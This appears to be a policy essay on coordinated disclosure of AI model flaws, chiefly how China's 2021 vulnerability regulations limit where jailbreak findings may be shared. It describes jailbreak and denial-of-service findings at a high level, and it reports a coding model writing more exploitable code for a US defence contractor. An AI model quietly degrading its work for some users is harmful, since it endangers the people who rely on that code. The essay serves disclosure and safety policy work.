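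Incident reports are easier to manage than flaw reports. There are fewer of them, and an authority can judge their seriousness from what happened instead of guessing what an attacker might do. A company can often describe the harm without supplying a working jailbreak, so the reports are less useful to anyone who steals them. But the reports arrive too late to prevent the first incident, which is a much bigger problem when a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon than when it gives a customer bad advice.

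### Legal protection for outside testers

All of these systems depend on people being willing to look for flaws. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without the company's permission may break its terms of use and could lose their account or face legal action. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on AI developers to protect independent researchers and set up better ways to receive their reports. They were introducing a paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, security and law.

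Companies usually protect researchers with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who act in good faith and follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. That is about 54 companies, or a fifth of the vendors in the study.

A safe harbour typically covers only the research that a company's policy allows, so someone who tests for jailbreaks may have no protection if the policy excludes them. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic's reward programme for model safety was open only to invited researchers, so an uninvited tester would have to rely on the company's other policies for protection. A developer could solve this problem by promising not to sue people who report jailbreaks responsibly, even if it doesn't pay them.

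A company's safe harbour promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, so a researcher studying a jailbreak that works on several chatbots needs one from every developer involved. Legislation could protect testers more reliably, but existing exemptions are narrow. The US Copyright Office, for instance, allows some security research on protected software, but this does not settle whether a tester has broken a chatbot's terms of use. The Cyber Resilience Act protects people from extra liability for filing a report, but not for the testing that came before it.

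Some evidence is illegal to possess, no matter what a company promises researchers. A researcher who tests whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does. FLARE-AI therefore refuses reports involving such material and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Child safety experts who advised its developers suggested that researchers could still file a separate report without the illegal material, so that the model's developer learns about the flaw.

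## What the limits on foreign sharing mean for international safety research

The 2021 regulations forbid people to give undisclosed information about a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A researcher in London who finds a jailbreak can send it to the model's developer, to CERT/CC and to a colleague in Toronto, but a researcher in Shanghai who did the same might break the law.

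It is unsettled whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a network product. The cases below assume that it does, as a cautious researcher would have to.

### Whom a researcher in Shanghai may tell

In the first five cases, the researcher has found an input that defeats the safeguards of an American company's model. In the last case, the flaw is in a Chinese open-weight model. Nobody has published either flaw, and no fix exists.

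| Recipient | May the researcher tell them? | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Yes | Little |
| A second foreign developer | Yes, if the input also works on its model | Whether a mere suspicion is enough |
| CERT/CC | No | Little |
| A foreign AI safety institute | No | Whether general test results count as information about a flaw |
| A co-author at a foreign university | No | Whether the ban covers a foreigner who works in China |
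| A company abroad that runs the Chinese model | Unclear | Whether it is a provider or only a user |

The researcher may send the American developer everything, including the working input, because the developer supplies the model. The developer may have no duty to tell MIIT about the flaw. The law firm Linklaters, in *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*, reads the regulations as covering foreign-owned companies in mainland China but apparently not companies registered overseas. MIIT might therefore never learn of the flaw unless the researcher chose to report it.

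If an input that exposes a flaw in one developer's model also works on a second developer's model, the second developer is also the provider of a flawed product. The researcher should therefore test the second model before writing to its developer, though this can be difficult because some American companies block access from China. Without a test, the message describes a flaw in another company's product, and the exception for reports to a product's provider may not cover it. *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, an Australian commentary in The Strategist, describes the exception narrowly, as applying when the vendor itself is overseas.

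The exception does not cover the coordinator CERT/CC, so a researcher in Shanghai who used the shared form FLARE-AI could select the developer as a recipient but not CERT/CC. The developer could still pass the report on, because the ban does not appear to apply to a company overseas.

Some AI companies refuse reports of jailbreaks. A researcher outside China whose report is refused can take it to CERT/CC or publish it, but a researcher in China may do neither until the developer offers a fix or the authorities agree to early publication, and so depends heavily on the developer.

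A foreign AI safety institute may test many companies' models, but it does not supply them, so the regulations' exception for product providers would not cover it. The regulations let a researcher request early publication of a flaw, but they have no procedure for requesting permission to share it confidentially with a foreign laboratory. They also do not specify how detailed a test result must be to count as information about a flaw, although a success rate for a broad class of attacks reveals much less than a working input.

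The ban on foreign sharing would also hinder joint research. A researcher in Toronto would be allowed to send a new jailbreak to a co-author in Shanghai, because the ban restricts only what leaves China. If the co-author then found a stronger version, sending it back would probably break the rule. The two could agree on a test procedure, run it separately and compare the details after a fix, but they would lose much of the benefit of working together. It is also unclear whether "overseas individual" covers only people outside China or also a foreigner employed at a Chinese university.

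The status of a foreign company that runs a Chinese open-weight model depends on how it uses the model. If it sells a customer-service assistant built on the model, it is the provider of a product that contains the flaw. The researcher would have a good argument for warning it directly, especially if they had tested the assistant. If the company uses the model only for its own staff, it is just a user, and the exception does not cover it.

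The Chinese developer could warn the company instead. Article 7 requires providers to notify affected users who need to act, and does not exclude users abroad. But such notices usually come with a fix, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it.

### What happened to reports of software flaws

The best evidence on whether such limits reduce reporting comes from ordinary software. In *Dragon Tails*, the Atlantic Council's 2022 study, Scott and colleagues examined whether Chinese contributions to the security of five foreign suppliers' products had fallen. They collected the suppliers' public records of flaws, noted which organisations were credited, and, where possible, identified each organisation's country.

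They then looked for changes around three dates. By their best estimate, the reporting duty first became public in July 2020, in connection with a draft data security law. The government issued the regulations in July 2021, and they took effect that September.

| Supplier | Records | Contributions from Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change linked to the regulations |
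| Microsoft | 4,355 | A sharp fall in July 2020 |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | A fall in April 2017, then a recovery from August 2020 |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change linked to the regulations |
| F5 | 335 | None identified at any time |

At Microsoft, the number of flaws credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July, and stayed near that level. Scott and colleagues used contributions from elsewhere to estimate that the average would otherwise have been 27 flaws a month. The actual average was 11, a fall of 61% (95% interval 37% to 86%). They call the result moderately convincing but not rigorous, because their model used only one predictor and the software's developers recommend at least five.

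The fall came a year before the government issued the regulations, and Qihoo 360 accounted for nearly all of it. The company made 691 of the 1,090 Chinese contributions before July 2020, but only 11 of the 230 after it. On 5 June 2020, the US Department of Commerce had added Qihoo 360 to its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. Scott and colleagues consider the sanctions a better explanation for the fall than the Chinese rules. Tencent's contributions fell a few months later, while Baidu's and Alibaba's had largely stopped around early 2019.

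The dates do not fit the sanctions perfectly either. Scott told SC Magazine in *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law* that the records do not show when researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft. Researchers often give a company 30 to 90 days before they publish, so many of the flaws in the July records probably reached Microsoft before the sanctions. If Qihoo 360 had stopped reporting in June, the drop would have appeared in later records.

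A change in how Microsoft credited the flaws would better explain the sudden fall. For about five months, the number of records crediting individuals, organisations of unknown nationality or nobody rose similarly. Scott and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have received these flaws from Qihoo 360 before the sanctions and then left out the company's name.

Benincasa found another reason for Qihoo 360's decline. One researcher, Yuki Chen, accounted for nearly 70% of the submissions from the company's main team reporting to Microsoft. In 2020 Chen left with several colleagues to found a security firm, Cyber Kunlun. Qihoo 360's submissions to Microsoft then dropped sharply, while Cyber Kunlun's rose. Between 2021 and 2023 the new firm made over 40% of Chinese submissions to Microsoft, and Chen made more than 60% of the firm's submissions.

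*Dragon Tails* also came too early to show much about the regulations' effects. Its Microsoft analysis covers about 20 months from July 2020, only about six of them after the rules took effect. Benincasa's data run to the end of 2023 and show that some leading researchers kept reporting to foreign companies. Chen did so for Cyber Kunlun, and the Chinese phone maker OPPO's submissions to Google's Android programme surged in 2022, largely because of one researcher it had hired. But Benincasa gives the Chinese share of reports only for 2017 to 2023 as a whole, so we can't tell from that figure whether the share fell after 2021.

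The Chinese government may still learn of a flaw that is reported to a foreign company. Cyber Kunlun is in the top tier of companies that supply flaws to the CNNVD, the MSS's database.

The foreign company that told Cary and Del Rosso it filed reports with MIIT but received none in return also saw a significant decrease in the flaws reported to it from China after the regulations. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that this is a single anecdote. The company is unnamed, and the account includes no figures. Researchers may have feared the new rules, reported to the state instead, or lost interest in the company's products.

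Researchers' interest seems to be shifting towards Chinese products. Benincasa told Insurance Journal that Chinese hacking contests now include Chinese electric vehicles, phones and computers, in line with a policy of relying less on American technology. This shift could reduce reports to foreign companies even if no researcher feared the law.

The most useful finding for AI safety may be that a few people did most of the vulnerability research. If jailbreak research is similarly concentrated, a rule that deters a handful of teams could do more harm than one would expect from a survey of average researchers. American sanctions on a single Chinese laboratory could have the same effect.

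### Chinese research on model flaws

Chinese universities and companies have continued to publish research on jailbreaks since the regulations took effect. In 2024 the Chinese *Journal of Computer Research and Development* devoted a special issue to large models and security. Its introduction, *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), presents 12 papers, including a survey of jailbreaks from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a set of difficult test questions from Fudan University and an account of the AI developer Zhipu's own safety work.

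The introduction to the journal issue describes a jailbreak as exploiting a model's 漏洞, the word the regulations use for a vulnerability. The term evidently did not stop the journal from printing the papers. However, a survey of known attacks discloses no new flaws, so the issue is only weak evidence of how researchers treat them.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more varied. ChinAI describes several findings about models, mostly from CAICT's November 2025 report. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) covers two projects that used AI to test proposed Chinese encryption standards. These projects concern cryptography rather than flaws in models, but they show how Chinese researchers handle new security findings.

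| Researchers | Finding | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Certain short inputs made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly | Public, with a working input. ChinAI mentions no earlier notice to DeepSeek. |
| CAICT and Ant Group | 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories | Public, with the model's name |
| CAICT | One Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack | Public, without the model's name |
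| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Weaknesses in three proposed encryption standards | The laboratory notified the designers and announced the finding in late November 2026 |
| Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China | 556 security findings about proposed encryption standards | A joint report on 30 November 2026 |

The Peking University finding comes closest to testing the ban on early publication. Endless reasoning ties up the computers that run a model, so an attacker could use it to slow the service for other users. Because this harms availability, it would fit even the narrow CVE definition of a vulnerability better than most jailbreaks do. Yet a Chinese cybersecurity platform covered the finding, and CAICT, which belongs to MIIT, repeated it. DeepSeek may already have had a remedy, such as a limit on the length of answers, in which case publication was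 lawful.

CAICT disclosed less about most of its own test results. It may have withheld the models' names to protect the companies' reputations or encourage them to take part, rather than to comply with the regulations.

The notice from Shanghai AI Laboratory looks like ordinary coordinated disclosure. The Finnish and Chinese universities went further by working together across the border. But the encryption designs were proposals that China had published for testing worldwide, not products in use, so neither project is evidence that researchers may share unpublished flaws in a commercial model.

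None of these examples shows a researcher holding back because of the regulations. But published papers are weak evidence about restraint, because flaws that researchers keep secret don't appear in them. A better test would compare when Chinese and foreign researchers notified developers of similar flaws, and whether they told anyone else.

Researchers who see others publish jailbreaks without trouble also cannot assume that the authorities will always allow it. Benincasa contrasts the penalty for Alibaba Cloud with the treatment of Pinduoduo, an online retailer that had assembled about 100 engineers and product managers to find flaws in Android phones and use them to spy on customers and competitors. Pinduoduo later disbanded the team but faced no penalty from regulators.

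### Telling a Chinese developer about a flaw

Foreign laboratories also have a reason not to report flaws to Chinese developers. An American laboratory might find a jailbreak that works on a Chinese open-weight model and, less often, on its own chatbot. If it told the Chinese developer, the developer might have to report the jailbreak to MIIT within two days. The MSS could probably see the report and might use the jailbreak on the American chatbot. In 2025, Microsoft limited what it shares with Chinese security companies because of a similar concern.

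The risk depends on which models the jailbreak works on. If it affects only the Chinese open-weight model, the laboratory has almost no reason to stay silent. If it also works on well-protected American models, the laboratory can fix its own chatbot before telling anyone, but it cannot fix its competitors' chatbots.

When CERT/CC told DeepSeek about the 2025 jailbreaks, which also worked on American chatbots, it took the risk that DeepSeek would report them to MIIT. Judging by its reply, DeepSeek may have seen no duty to do so, but a foreign laboratory can't count on this. In an interview quoted by ChinAI, Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says China regulates the most advanced models mainly through researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government", not through mandatory regular testing by people who try to break the models.

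If foreign laboratories stay silent about model flaws, they leave some Americans exposed. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (June 2026) reported that cheap Chinese models were quickly gaining customers across the United States. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400, and Microsoft was considering adding Chinese models to its platforms. A company that builds a product on such a model needs to know about the model's flaws even if it never deals with the Chinese developer.

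Limits on foreign sharing matter for flaws like the one reported in Alibaba's programming model, Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was asked to write an application for an American defence contractor. The code it wrote for a Chinese organisation was less vulnerable. This does not show that Alibaba intended the difference, since a model can pick up such habits from its training data.

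American programmers who use Qwen3-Coder would want to know immediately about a flaw in the model. A researcher in the United States who found one could warn them or publish the result. If the flaw counts as a vulnerability under China's 2021 regulations, a researcher in Shanghai who found it first could tell Alibaba, the model's developer, but not an American company that only uses the model.

### Possible remedies

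#### An exemption for safety research

An exemption would help most where the ban is clearest, such as on sharing with foreign institutes and co-authors. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed a similar exemption in a draft list of technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, including AI tools that search for vulnerabilities. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source code, according to the Russian security site SecurityLab in *Великая китайская нейростена* (2026). It would also simplify licences for some joint research.

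The same draft list could make joint work harder, because a program that generates jailbreaks might count as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. The list is not final, but Chinese companies already have to register exports of the technologies on it before transferring them to foreign partners.

For an exemption to work, officials must distinguish safety research from preparation for an attack, even though both can use the same inputs. They must also trust the recipient. A foreign AI safety institute may belong to a government that also employs hackers. Scott and colleagues note that the United Kingdom, like the United States, has a process for deciding what to do with the flaws its agencies find. Chinese officials could object to sending jailbreaks to a British institute for the same reason that foreign laboratories distrust MIIT.

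Exempting a few named institutes from the ban on overseas sharing would be easier to negotiate, but would not help most university researchers. MIIT could help more people by announcing that the ban does not apply to model-level flaws, which would leave the rules for ordinary software unchanged.

#### Sharing warnings without the working input

A researcher could tell others how serious a jailbreak is and which defences stop it, but keep the input secret. This works only if the recipient can act on the warning and cannot use it to reconstruct the jailbreak. A warning about a familiar kind of attack may meet both conditions, because the recipient already has examples to test. If the attack is of a new kind, a warning precise enough to be useful may also reveal the method.

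The law is another obstacle for researchers in China. Its ban on foreign sharing covers undisclosed information about a flaw, not just the inputs that trigger it, so sharing even a severity rating could violate the ban.

The approach is more promising for reports going into China. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model, test a secret input on it and tell the developer only the success rate and which defences reduced it. MIIT would then receive no working jailbreak. The developer would have to ask the laboratory to test each attempted fix, which is practical for a few serious jailbreaks but not for hundreds of variants.

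#### Notifying several developers at once

If a jailbreak affects several companies' models, telling them all at once reduces the chance that one company's fix will expose the others. The ban should allow a researcher in China to do this, as long as the jailbreak works on each company's model.

The two-day deadline is the main difficulty. If a Chinese developer is among those told about a flaw, the others may have only two days before MIIT receives a report. In that time they might be able to add a filter to a hosted chatbot, but probably not retrain a model. Telling the Chinese developer last would give the others longer, but it would also delay protection for everyone who uses the Chinese model, including American companies.

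The US government could also require companies to tell it about any flaw they report to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso reject this for software because they think the government could do little with the reports. A safety institute could do more with a jailbreak, since it could use the jailbreak to test other companies' models and warn their developers. But the rule would also give a second government a working jailbreak.

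#### A neutral coordinator

A coordinator could verify a jailbreak, find the affected developers and agree on a publication date with them. Researchers in China would have to be able to use it legally, and developers elsewhere would have to trust it. Researchers in China can't legally use CERT/CC, but they can use its Chinese counterpart, CNCERT/CC. CNCERT/CC has incident-response contracts with 31 countries, according to a Chinese government paper that Cary and Del Rosso cite. But an office of China's Ministry of State Security is among the partners that receive data from CNCERT/CC's vulnerability database, so foreign developers have good reason not to trust it. A new body in a third country might win more trust, but China would have to exempt it from the ban on foreign sharing.

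Scott and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies develop a way to receive and check anonymous reports. Anonymity might protect a researcher in China from discovery, but it would not make the report legal. A developer may also need to ask questions to reproduce a jailbreak, and each exchange makes it harder for the researcher to stay anonymous.

Some of their other proposals do not need China's consent. They want the US government to track where reports of flaws are declining and to pay extra, perhaps double, for the kinds that are missing. For AI, the government could pay testers outside China to examine downloaded copies of the Chinese open-weight models that American companies use most and to warn those companies directly.

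China has taken a more cooperative approach in its encryption competition. In September 2026 it published 119 proposed designs and invited researchers worldwide to test them before it chose any. Nobody relies on the designs yet, so revealing a weakness puts no users at risk. An AI developer could likewise let foreign researchers test a model's safeguards before release and agree in advance that they may share what they find. But if a jailbreak also worked on older models already in use, publishing it would still put people at risk.
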